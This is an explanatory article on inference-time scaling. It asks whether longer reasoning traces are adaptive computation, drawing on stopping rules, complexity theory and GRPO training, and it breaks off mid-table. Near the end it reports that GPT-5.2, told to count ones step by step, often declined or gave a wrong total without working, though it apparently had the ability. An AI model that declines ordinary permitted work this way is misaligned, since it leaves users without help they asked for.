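# Inference-time scaling and whether longer reasoning traces are adaptive computation

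## What inference-time scaling is, and what it means to call it adaptive

Inference-time scaling, also called test-time scaling, means using more computation when a trained language model answers a question, in the hope of a better answer. Its best-known form is found in reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write a long stretch of text before answering. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which displays this reasoning text in full.

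Reasoning models write far more on some questions than on others. A common explanation, which developers use to describe their products, is that the model computes more because the problem requires more computation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group think this explanation is mostly wishful. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about meaning, because people can easily confuse the explanation with two weaker claims that are much easier to support.

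### Tokens and what they cost

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each new token, the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, passes them through a fixed stack of layers, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The number of layers is the same whether the question is "what is 1 + 1" or an olympiad problem.

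So each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. The model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them to produce any one token. By the usual rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per active parameter, that comes to about 74 billion operations per token, whatever the question. The amount isn't exactly constant because the model also relates each new token to all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

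Within a single attempt, a model of this design can use more computation on a hard question mainly by writing more before it answers. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

Intermediate tokens are the tokens a model generates after the question and before its final answer. A trace is one complete sequence of them, and trace length is the number of tokens in it. Intermediate tokens are more often called "chain of thought" or "thinking", but Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to these names because using them assumes what still needs to be shown. By intermediate tokens they mean the raw output. They exclude the tidied summary that OpenAI shows users in place of o1's hidden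 trace, and also calls to outside tools, which have effects beyond the model. They accept that models do better on many tasks when they produce intermediate tokens first, but they dispute what people infer from the tokens, including from their number.

Producing a longer trace is only one way to use more compute at inference. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from sampling and search. In sampling, the model produces many complete attempts at the same question, and a majority vote or a scoring program selects the answer. In search, a procedure scores unfinished attempts, drops the weak ones and extends the promising ones.

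These methods fail in different ways. If a single trace starts from a misconception, the model has to correct itself later in that trace, because there is no other attempt to use. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. A scoring program can give high scores to some wrong answers, and a larger pool of candidates will contain more of them.

The methods also combine. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, the model scored 74% on AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. It scored 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Majority voting raised R1's score on the same exam from 79.8% to 86.7%. A vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, which suggests that sampling helps mainly when the single attempts are already fairly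 good.

### How longer traces came to be read as more thinking

The o1 post plotted accuracy on AIME against the amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and, in a second plot, against the computation spent at test time, which OpenAI described as "time spent thinking". Accuracy rose in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so equal steps along them stood for equal multiples of computation. The post compared o1's chain of thought to "how a human may think for a long time" before answering a difficult question. Readers quickly took the second plot as evidence of a general law. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, refers to "new test-time scaling laws" and interprets the trace as a search that the model carries out implicitly as it writes.

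DeepSeek published a different kind of plot, which tracked R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, during training. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its prompt asked for reasoning first and an answer second, and its reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the format right. Over the course of training, its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues called the growth in length "a steady increase in thinking time throughout training" and attributed it to "intrinsic adaptation". They also wrote that R1-Zero "learns to allocate more thinking time to a problem", a phrase repeated in teaching material such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

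"Allocate" is a strong word for that plot. Its horizontal axis is training steps and its vertical axis is an average over questions, so it cannot distinguish a model that learned to write more where more was useful from one that learned to write more on everything. (What made the responses grow is a separate question, with several candidate answers.)

For the finished R1, however, Guo and colleagues do compare token use across problems. They write that R1, unlike voting and tree search, "dynamically allocates computational resources during inference according to the complexity" of the problem. As evidence, they report that R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the most challenging ones, and that it tends to use fewer than 100 on something like 1 + 1. They concede that R1 still overthinks some simple questions. Their claim that R1 is adaptive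 is the one that the critics attack.

By late 2026, inference-time scaling has become a name for nearly any extra work at the time of use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes repeated sampling, voting, search and tool use under the term. Adaptivity has become a product feature. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Adaptive thinking*, states that Claude "evaluates each request and decides for itself whether to think and how much". On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic keeps this mode permanently on and no longer accepts a fixed token budget. Users instead pick an effort setting that governs how deeply the model thinks. AWS, the Amazon cloud division that resells Claude, states in its own *Adaptive thinking* that the mode "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. Such a comparison is evidence about how well the mode allocates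 tokens only if both modes use the same total number, because otherwise the better mode may simply have used more.

The long agent runs that now attract most of the attention are poor evidence on this question. In these runs, a model works through many steps, writing a fresh trace at each, calling tools and reading the results, often with a checker that sends bad work back. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that a higher effort level in its programming tool makes the model think longer, but also read more files, verify more and get further through a task before checking in with the user. If the agent fails at low effort and succeeds at high effort, the cause may be a test it ran or a file it opened. Its success shows that the whole system makes good use of computation, but does not isolate the effect of trace length.

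### Three claims that go under one name

People who say that a reasoning model "thinks longer" may have any of three things in mind.

Generating more tokens takes more computation. This follows from how the models work, and it would be true even if the trace were random words.

The average claim, which is empirical, is that larger budgets raise average accuracy. Hariri and colleagues express it with a curve G(B), the expected score over a population of problems when a method is limited to a budget B. They add that "scaling" does not imply that the curve rises everywhere, and for some methods it turns down. The o1 plot supports the average claim over the range OpenAI measured.

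The adaptivity claim is that the model gives each problem the amount of computation that problem needs, and only this should be called adaptive computation. The claim is about how tokens are distributed across problems, which an average over problems doesn't show. If a developer doubled the length of every trace, average accuracy might well rise even though the model would not be adapting its computation to individual problems.

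Critics sometimes conflate the claims too. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), a study from Kambhampati's group, describes inference-time scaling as "the idea that models perform problem-adaptive computation", then argues that training on final answers gives little reason to expect such computation. This description is too strong as a definition, because Hariri and colleagues define scaling without mentioning adaptivity, and the o1 curve would still hold if the adaptivity claim were completely refuted. Given DeepSeek's wording, though, it is a reasonably fair account of what some developers have said.

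### Adaptive computation with a stopping rule and a price

Machine learning had a precise version of the idea well before reasoning models. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary of it, the state, from each item to the next. Such a network normally updates its state once per item. Graves allowed several updates per item and added a halting unit, an extra output that produces a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network keeps updating until these numbers add up to at least 0.99, then moves to the next item.

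Suppose the halting unit produces 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.7. The running total is 0.1, then 0.4, then 1.1, so the network stops after three updates. Its output for that item is a weighted average of the three intermediate outputs, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and the remaining 0.6.

This gives the network a means of stopping and no reason to use it. Left alone, Graves remarks, the network would tend to ponder every input for as long as it could, putting off the moment at which it can be wrong. He therefore charged for the time. In training, the network minimizes

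prediction error + τ × ponder cost,

where the ponder cost of an item is the number of updates plus the leftover weight (3 + 0.6 = 3.6 in the example) and τ is a price that the experimenter sets. The price matters a great deal. Graves lists the network's sensitivity to it as a weakness of the method, and he had no principled way to choose it unless someone could say what an error costs relative to a unit of computing time.

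He tested the method on tasks whose difficulty he could increase. One was to determine whether a string of up to 64 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Networks without the mechanism got almost 40% of these wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, average error fell under 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of updates grew about linearly with the number of digits. On addition, the networks that used the fewest updates needed about one more for each extra digit, which is what long addition should take. On a task with chains of logic gates, some networks used more than ten updates on a single gate, the easiest input, so a stopping rule and a penalty on computation do not guarantee that a network avoids unnecessary updates.

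A reasoning model also has a kind of stopping rule, because at some point it writes the marker that closes its trace. But a model trained purely on final answers isn't penalized for writing a longer trace. Guo and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they conjecture that the gap between easy and hard problems would widen "if token budget allocation were explicitly modeled during training".

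Graves's charge is one case of a more general principle: continue while the expected gain exceeds the cost. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, takes a one-step version of it from work on metareasoning by Russell and Wefald in 1991. Let V be the expected value of stopping now with the best answer at hand, and κ the cost of one more unit of computation. Another unit is worth having when

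E[V(after one more unit) − V(now)] > κ.

*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) applies the principle to traces. It scores a stopped trace as A − λL, where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens so far, and λ is the rise in the chance of being right that would justify writing one more token. Its rule compares stopping now with continuing and then stopping at the best later point. A check that takes 500 tokens may leave the answer unchanged until the last few, so a rule that looked only one token ahead would stop before the check could help.

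Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that any rule of this kind needs both the probability that the answer would be right if the model stopped now and the probability that it will be right at the end. For example, a 60% chance of being right at the end is a reason to continue if the current answer has a 20% chance of being right, but a reason to stop if it has a 90% chance.

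### A worked example

Suppose a model can write either a short trace of 1,000 tokens or a long one of 8,000. Using the long trace instead of the short one raises its chance of being right from 90% to 92% on an easy problem and from 20% to 60% on a hard one.

| Long trace on | Easy problem | Hard problem | Total tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 90% | 20% | 2,000 | 55% |
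| the easy one | 92% | 20% | 9,000 | 56% |
| the hard one | 90% | 60% | 9,000 | 75% |
| both | 92% | 60% | 16,000 | 76% |

Using long traces on every problem instead of none raises the average from 55% to 76%, so the average claim holds here without any adaptivity. The adaptivity claim is about the two middle rows, which both use 9,000 tokens but differ by 19 points solely because of which problem got the long trace. A model that chose that problem by coin flip would average 65.5%, so even a respectable score at 9,000 tokens would not show that the model had placed its long trace well.

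The decision to stop or continue also depends on λ, the penalty per token. A long trace uses 7,000 extra tokens. At λ = 0.00001, one of the values that Ehab and colleagues used in training, those tokens must add at least 7 percentage points to be worthwhile. They add 2 points on the easy problem and 40 on the hard one, so the rule stops early on the easy problem and continues on the hard one. At λ = 0.000002, another of their values, the extra tokens need to add only 1.4 points, so the rule continues on both. "What the problem needs" therefore depends on the problem, on what this model can do with more tokens, and on how heavily somebody chooses to penalize them.

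We can add a third problem that the model cannot solve at either length, and allow tokens for only one long trace. The average over the three problems is 50% if the long trace goes to the hard problem, 37.3% if it goes to the easy one, and 36.7% if it goes to the unsolvable one. Writing long traces for both the hard and the unsolvable problem also gives 50%, but uses 17,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

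Difficulty tracking and useful allocation usually occur together, but they are distinct properties. Difficulty tracking means that traces are longer on harder problems, whether or not the extra tokens help. Useful allocation means that the model uses tokens where they raise the chance of a correct answer and saves them where they do not. A model that gives its longest trace to an unsolvable problem tracks difficulty but does not allocate tokens usefully. Wang draws a similar distinction between "difficulty registration" and "deliberation allocation", which is how a system distributes further work once it has met a difficulty.

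Graves's experiments include a case where useful allocation of computation did not follow difficulty. He trained a network to predict the next character of Wikipedia's source text, which includes arbitrary identification numbers. The digits in these numbers are among the hardest characters to predict, and the network's error on them was high, but it spent no additional updates on them. Graves found this unsurprising, since more computation would not have improved the predictions.

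Some simple stopping rules produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a rule ends the trace once the model is 90% likely to be right. It stops after 1,000 tokens on the easy problem, continues longer on the hard one, and uses all the available tokens on the unsolvable one. Trace length would closely track difficulty, but the largest share of tokens would go to the unsolvable problem, where they did no good. Ehab and colleagues prove more generally that a system that only compares its chance of being right with a fixed threshold can do worse than the best stopping policy by an arbitrarily large factor, even if it knows that chance exactly at every step.

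A long trace that ends in a wrong answer is not necessarily a waste. In the example, the answer to the hard problem is still wrong 40% of the time after 8,000 tokens, but at the first of the two prices the tokens were worth using. As Wang notes, an agent has to judge the value of continuing before it knows the outcome.

### Three measures of difficulty

Difficulty tracking needs a measure of difficulty, and researchers use at least three that do not always agree.

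One measure of a problem's difficulty is the number of steps a known algorithm takes to solve it. Palod and colleagues use this measure for mazes, counting the operations of A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Graves's digit counts serve the same purpose. The number is exact and doesn't depend on the model being tested. But the model may not be following that algorithm. If it has found a shortcut or remembers something close to the answer, the step count overstates the work it needed to do. The count can also understate how hard a problem is for the model. An empty grid takes A* almost no work, but a network that has only seen mazes can still fail to solve it.

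For DeepSeek's figures of 7,000 and 18,000 tokens, Guo and colleagues ranked problems by Pass@1, the share of R1's single attempts that were correct. This measures what is hard for the model itself, which is arguably what it should adapt to. But Pass@1 and trace length come from the same model, so they can distort each other. If the model starts repeating itself or reaches its length limit, it produces both a long trace and a wrong answer, and the problem looks hard because the trace was long. DeepSeek's plot counts the tokens used in reaching correct answers, which removes much of this worry, but it doesn't address the unsolvable problems in the example above because such a count excludes them.

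Human solving time is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model and can be used for problems with no canonical algorithm. Wang builds on a 2025 study in which de Varda and colleagues found that the trace lengths of reasoning models follow human response times across seven kinds of task. But what slows people down may not slow a language model. Wang had to leave out 168 arithmetic problems because the reasoning models made almost no mistakes on them. Measured by failure rate, those problems are all equally easy for the models, regardless of how long people take to solve them.

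A study can therefore correctly find that trace length tracks difficulty on one measure but not on another, and some of the disagreement over reasoning models has this form. None of the three measures captures how much another thousand tokens would help, which is what useful allocation depends on. Wang proposes measuring this by randomly assigning repeated runs of the same model on the same problem to different token budgets, asking for an answer when the trace ends or the budget runs out, and recording how often the answer is right at each budget. Random assignment is essential because a model that ends its own traces may stop early because it found the solution quickly, so comparing short traces with long ones mixes the effect of length with the reasons for it. If accuracy on a problem rises with the assigned budget, long traces can be worth generating for that problem even when many of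 them fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens help very little.

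## What extra tokens allow a transformer to compute

The best argument that hard problems need longer traces comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and some computations require more steps that each depend on the last than those layers can perform. The model gets more steps by writing tokens and reading them back. This argument doesn't depend on what the words in the trace mean.

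### How a written token adds depth

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its text and revises that list layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's list separately. Layer 10 can use only what layer 9 produced for the same token and earlier ones. So the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before is about as long as the stack of layers. A longer question adds work that the model can do in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen this chain.

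Writing tokens lets a transformer get around its fixed number of layers. Each token is chosen from the top layer's output and becomes input to layer 1, so the whole stack can build on it. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle run through a chain of about 60,000 layers. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2023) calls this the model's "effective depth" and points out that it grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Each token passes little information back to layer 1, less than 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000.

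Feng and colleagues studied two school exercises, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations, using arithmetic modulo a prime to keep the numbers small. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once must fail on long enough inputs, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. If it writes out the working, a transformer with five layers or fewer can solve both exercises without its width growing. The obstacle to answering at once is that the steps have to happen in order, since a wide enough model could do the total amount of arithmetic in parallel.

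### What each length of trace makes possible

The general theorems compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, using a total number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, assuming the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to record a position in the text.

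*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how writing intermediate tokens before answering changes what a transformer can compute. Here n is the length of the input.

| Intermediate tokens | At n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | about 10 | only problems in L, the class solvable with a very small working memory |
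| proportional to n | about 1,000 | at least everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps |
| polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |

The lower half of the table relies on a construction in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved along its tape. To find what the current square of the tape holds, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's location, then looks back for the last token that recorded a write there. The construction needs a small change to how the model normalizes its numbers and an idealized form of attention, in which a head gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest. The upper limits do not depend on these assumptions.

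*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows why a handful of tokens adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. If the tokens are binary digits, a trace of 10 has only 1,024 possible contents, so a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. A trace of 1,000 digits has 2^1000 possible contents, which is too many to try. The paper also proves that, even with constant precision, a trace of T tokens is enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates. Each token records the value of one gate, which the model can look up when it computes later gates. The proof allows a different set of weights for every input length, whereas language models in practice use the same weights for all lengths.

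Much of the gap between what a transformer can compute with a trace and without one depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists widely believe this conjecture, but the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) still lists as open whether TC0 differs even from the much larger class P.

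### Counting the tokens for one task

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, a list of N instructions rearranges them, and the task is to determine whether they end up in their original order. There are only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton can do this. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates its state after each.

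Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE, and a transformer must say whether three instructions return them to that order: swap the first two cups, move the last cup to the front, and swap the second and fourth. The successive orders are BACDE, EBACD and ECABD, so the answer is no. If every order has its own token, the trace needs one token per instruction and one for the answer, which makes 4 tokens here and 1,001 for 1,000 instructions. This is the count in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem for automata. To write each new order, the model needs the previous order and the next instruction. An attention head can find that instruction by counting the orders already written, and a small network then looks up the result. If an instruction can be any rearrangement, the lookup table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

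The model can also do this without a trace by combining instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time. That leaves 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of N, so any fixed number of layers is too few once N is large enough. But if a round took two layers, a 60-layer model would have room for 30 rounds, enough for about a billion instructions. So although the theorem implies that every fixed depth fails at some length, it doesn't imply that a large model needs a trace for 1,000 instructions.

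In practice, small models fail much sooner. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task under three conditions. In the first, the model learned to give the answer directly. In the second, it learned to write out the partial results and read them back. The third controlled for the extra information in the partial results by training the model to produce each one from the input alone, without reading the earlier ones. Only the models that read their own partial results solved the task well. The others mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. On addition modulo 7, which a parallel method can handle, the control did reasonably well up to moderate lengths. The trace therefore helped most on the tasks that are serial according to the theory.

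### How short a trace can be

The theorems discussed so far show that a certain number of tokens is enough. Supporting the view that longer traces are adaptive computation also requires lower bounds, which prove that fewer tokens would not be enough. Such proofs are recent.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. For parity, Graves's task of telling whether a binary string has an odd number of ones, they proved that the trace must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. Their proof fixes some of the digits to values that draw the attention heads away from the rest, so that every internal value of the model depends on only a few of the unfixed digits. Fixing those few for each token of the trace determines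 the whole trace and the answer. If the trace is much shorter than the string, many digits remain unfixed but can't affect the answer. Flipping any one of them still changes the parity, so the model must get some strings wrong.

This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. The same method shows that multiplication and finding a median also require traces that grow at least linearly with input length. These bounds cover only the worst case, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic form of attention would permit shorter traces that a model can still learn. They also trained models on shortened traces that kept only every k-th partial result, using strings of up to 500 digits. The models succeeded when k was about 3 or less. Parity is in TC0, so by the circuit theorems it might need no trace. But transformers trained without a trace struggle with parity on long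 strings, so the circuit classes understate how much a trace helps in practice.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that, wherever the text is split in two, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individually chosen tokens can cross the split each time the model writes a token. Under this limit, three tasks need traces at least proportional to the length of the input: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list that combine with the last one to give a multiple of some m, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. But in a list where each entry gives the position of the next entry to visit, following κ hops takes at most κ tokens, however long the list is.

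They then measured how many tokens commercial models use on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 instances at each size. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon dropped to chance accuracy as inputs grew. At every other effort setting it was almost always right, and its token count rose roughly linearly with input size, consistent with the growth the theory requires. On tasks that are easy under the theory and so don't require longer and longer traces, such as finding the largest number in a list or checking two strings for equality, it used far fewer tokens and the count did not keep rising. This rules out the explanation that the model simply writes more after a longer prompt.

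Only the shape of the curve matches. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for 200 words of visible working, accuracy on the number-matching and path tasks was still nearly perfect at the largest problem size, so the model's own traces were much longer than necessary. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too tight. At the same problem size, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the number-matching task and on counting ones against zeros, and it was right only about three-quarters of the time on the counting task.

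A lower bound on trace length shows that no fixed token budget is enough for inputs of every size, which is a good reason to let trace length vary. But meeting the bound isn't enough for adaptivity, because a model could do so by writing far too much on every input.

### Which kind of difficulty calls for more tokens

The size of the cup example can be measured by the number of instructions or the number of possible orders. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, asked which of the two determines the best length for a trace. They used ten tasks that can be described as finite automata, including checking whether brackets balance, following a pointer around an array and tracking players who swap positions. This let them generate versions of each task with a chosen number of steps N and states k. For the parity of 00110, N is 5 and k is 2.

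Lee and colleagues gave the models no instruction about length. For each model and each version of a task, they grouped the responses by length, measured each group's accuracy, and called the length with the highest accuracy the "critical length". Shorter and longer responses were both less likely to be correct.

In all eleven models for which Lee and colleagues report correlations, the critical length rose with the number of steps. The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 and averaged 0.80. The correlation with the number of states averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.88 to 0.84. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may use shortcuts in place of the full automaton. The construction in the cup example suggests a simpler reason, which is that each step depends on the one before and so needs more tokens, while extra states only enlarge a lookup table stored in the weights. Going from five cups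 to seven raises the number of orders from 120 to 5,040, but the trace stays at N + 1 tokens if each order still has its own token.

The finding fits the theory, but the study can't show that the best length causes the accuracy, because the models ended their own traces instead of working to randomly assigned budgets, as Wang proposes. The critical length also has to be one of the lengths that a model happened to produce. If a model writes more whenever a problem has more steps, the critical length will rise along with its other trace lengths, whether or not the extra tokens help solve the problem. The number of states is also a loose measure for some tasks. For a task about Python code, it is the size of the program's syntax tree, and for a puzzle about who is lying, both N and k are the number of people.

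The predicted length had some practical value. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the critical length from N and k, applied it to held-out versions of the tasks, and kept only responses close to the predicted length. Average accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0% for DeepSeek's R1 and from 96.3% to 97.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Across all fifteen models, the gains ranged from zero to 3.8 percentage points.

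### Tokens with nothing in them

In an early test from 2022, Wei and colleagues examined whether a trace helps just by adding computation. They had a model write one dot for each token the problem seemed to need, and it did no better than when it answered directly. The theory of depth explains this result, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result back to the first layer. Li and colleagues give the same explanation.

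Filler tokens such as dots add width, because each one is another position at which the layers can work in parallel. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues saw some benefit from training models with a special "pause" token. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler tokens can help on some tasks that split into parallel parts, but only after special training. Nobody can read this extra work in the model's trace. Even with polynomially many filler tokens, the model can still solve only problems in TC0.

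Amiri and colleagues later showed that, in a simplified transformer, a trace made only of dots would have to be longer than any polynomial in the input length to solve parity, while a trace of partial results needs just one token per digit. When they trained models, dots helped much less than partial results, even when the dots far outnumbered the input digits. So the number of tokens is a poor measure of the serial computation in a trace. If a thousand tokens depend on one another, they can hold a chain of steps a thousand times as long as they could if the model would have written the same tokens whatever it had computed.

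Latent reasoning models remove the words but keep the feedback, by feeding the model's top-layer activations straight back in as the next input without first turning them into a token. This adds depth just as a written token does, and it passes on more information. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested two such designs, Coconut and CODI, built on the small model GPT-2. They cut each model's six latent steps short and asked for the answer early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models often gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six, so they made little use of the extra depth. Coconut scored 98% on the harder set, against 76% for the same base model trained to answer directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the puzzles may be too easy or that the benefit came from the training procedure. Because the directly trained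 model scored only 76%, the training procedure looks like the better explanation for the harder set.

### From possible weights to trained ones

The limits in these theorems hold for any choice of weights, so training can't overcome them in a model that fits the assumptions. The constructions are weaker evidence about real models because they show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this does not imply a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively.

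Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones in a string step by step, a procedure that certainly works. It often declined to do so, or gave a wrong total without working through the steps. With internal reasoning on, it almost always got these problems right, so it probably had the ability.

When Li, Feng and Amiri and their colleagues got transformers to learn serial tasks, they trained them on examples that contained the correct partial results in the right order, and the models learned to reproduce these one token at a time. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples. Its reward would have been the same for any intermediate tokens that led to the same answer in the right format, even if they made no use of the depth they added.

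## What a reward for the final answer asks of the tokens before it

A reward like R1-Zero's doesn't score the trace, so critics of the adaptive reading argue that nothing ties the trace's length to what the problem needs. Palod and colleagues see "little reason to expect such adaptivity given how these models are trained". They regard intermediate tokens as samples of what the model was already likely to write, so a long trace may be an arbitrary by-product.

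Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, make the same case about R1. They also object that its training gives every token an equal share of the reward, whereas reinforcement learning is supposed to identify which actions led to it.

Palod and colleagues apply the argument to two kinds of training, fine-tuning on supplied traces and reinforcement learning. It needs separate treatment for each.

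### Learning from supplied traces

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects problems with traces and answers, and trains the model to predict each example token by token. The traces may come from people, a solver program or another language model. Developers often keep only traces that end in a correct answer, without checking the steps that lead to it.

In the usual form of fine-tuning, the loss penalizes poor predictions of every token, including those in the trace and the marker that ends it. Palod and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the optimization pressure in fine-tuning also applies only to the final output. At each point in a trace, the model learns how often similar examples ended there, so it reproduces the lengths of its examples and whatever relation those lengths had to difficulty.

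Their own maze experiment shows this. They trained a model on records of A* search, whose length is proportional to the number of search operations. Such data probably ties length to difficulty as closely as training data can. On new mazes from the same generator, the model's trace lengths roughly followed those of A*, but on some differently built mazes they did not. The training signal carried information about length, but what the model learned from it did not generalize to those mazes.

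Imitation also trains a smaller model on traces of the length R1 used, but the smaller model may need more steps than R1 or get no benefit from some of the steps R1 took. The loss can't correct this mismatch because it doesn't depend on how likely the smaller model is to answer correctly.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others that the model wrote for the same question. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, set out the procedure. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of a response measures how much better it did than the group:

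advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in the response receives the same advantage. The update raises each token's probability, given the text before it, if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Suppose the model writes four responses, two short and two long, and gets one of each right.

| Response | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
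|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | 500 | incorrect | 0 | −1 |
| C | 5,000 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| D | 5,000 | incorrect | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Length does not enter into it, and response A gets no bonus for reaching the right answer with a tenth of the tokens. (The original GRPO formula also divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length, which affects length by a separate route.)

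The reward for the final answer also credits the decision to stop. Each token a model adds to its trace is also a decision not to end it, so response C credits thousands of decisions to continue and one decision to stop. Suppose all four responses share their first 500 tokens, after which A and B stop while C and D continue. A's advantage raises the probability of stopping at that point and B's lowers it, while C's raises the probability of continuing and D's lowers it, so the four effects cancel out.

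If both long responses had been correct and both short ones wrong, all four would have pushed the model toward continuing, and the reverse results would have made all four push it toward stopping. So a reward based only on the final answer affects trace length whenever length and correctness are correlated among responses to the same question.

When all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Questions that the model always or never solves therefore don't train it to write longer or shorter traces. Its traces on those questions can still change in length, because training on other questions changes the same weights.

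### The pressure on the decision to stop

A short calculation gives the general rule. Pick a point in the trace that the model reaches with probability S, and let h be the probability that it stops there. Its expected reward is

If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward at any point in the trace is (reward from traces that ended earlier) + S × [h × P(correct if it stops now) + (1 − h) × P(correct if it continues)], where S is the probability that the trace reaches that point and h is the probability that it stops there once it has.

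The earlier traces don't depend on h. Raising h slightly, with everything else fixed, therefore changes the expected reward at the rate

S × [P(correct if it stops now) − P(correct if it continues)].

Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, prove this formula for a different kind of system, a network that can refine its internal representation up to eight times before choosing an action, for example when controlling a simulated robot. Their version also subtracts a penalty for each refinement. The algebra is the same if the steps are tokens, the penalty is zero and the value of stopping is the chance of a correct answer.

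In the earlier example, a model could stop at 1,000 tokens or continue to 8,000. The table includes the three problems from that example and adds one where the model's answer no longer changes after 1,000 tokens and another where the model tends to replace a correct answer with a wrong one as it continues reasoning.

| Problem | Correct if it stops | Correct if it continues | Difference, in points | Pressure |
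|---|---|---|---|---|
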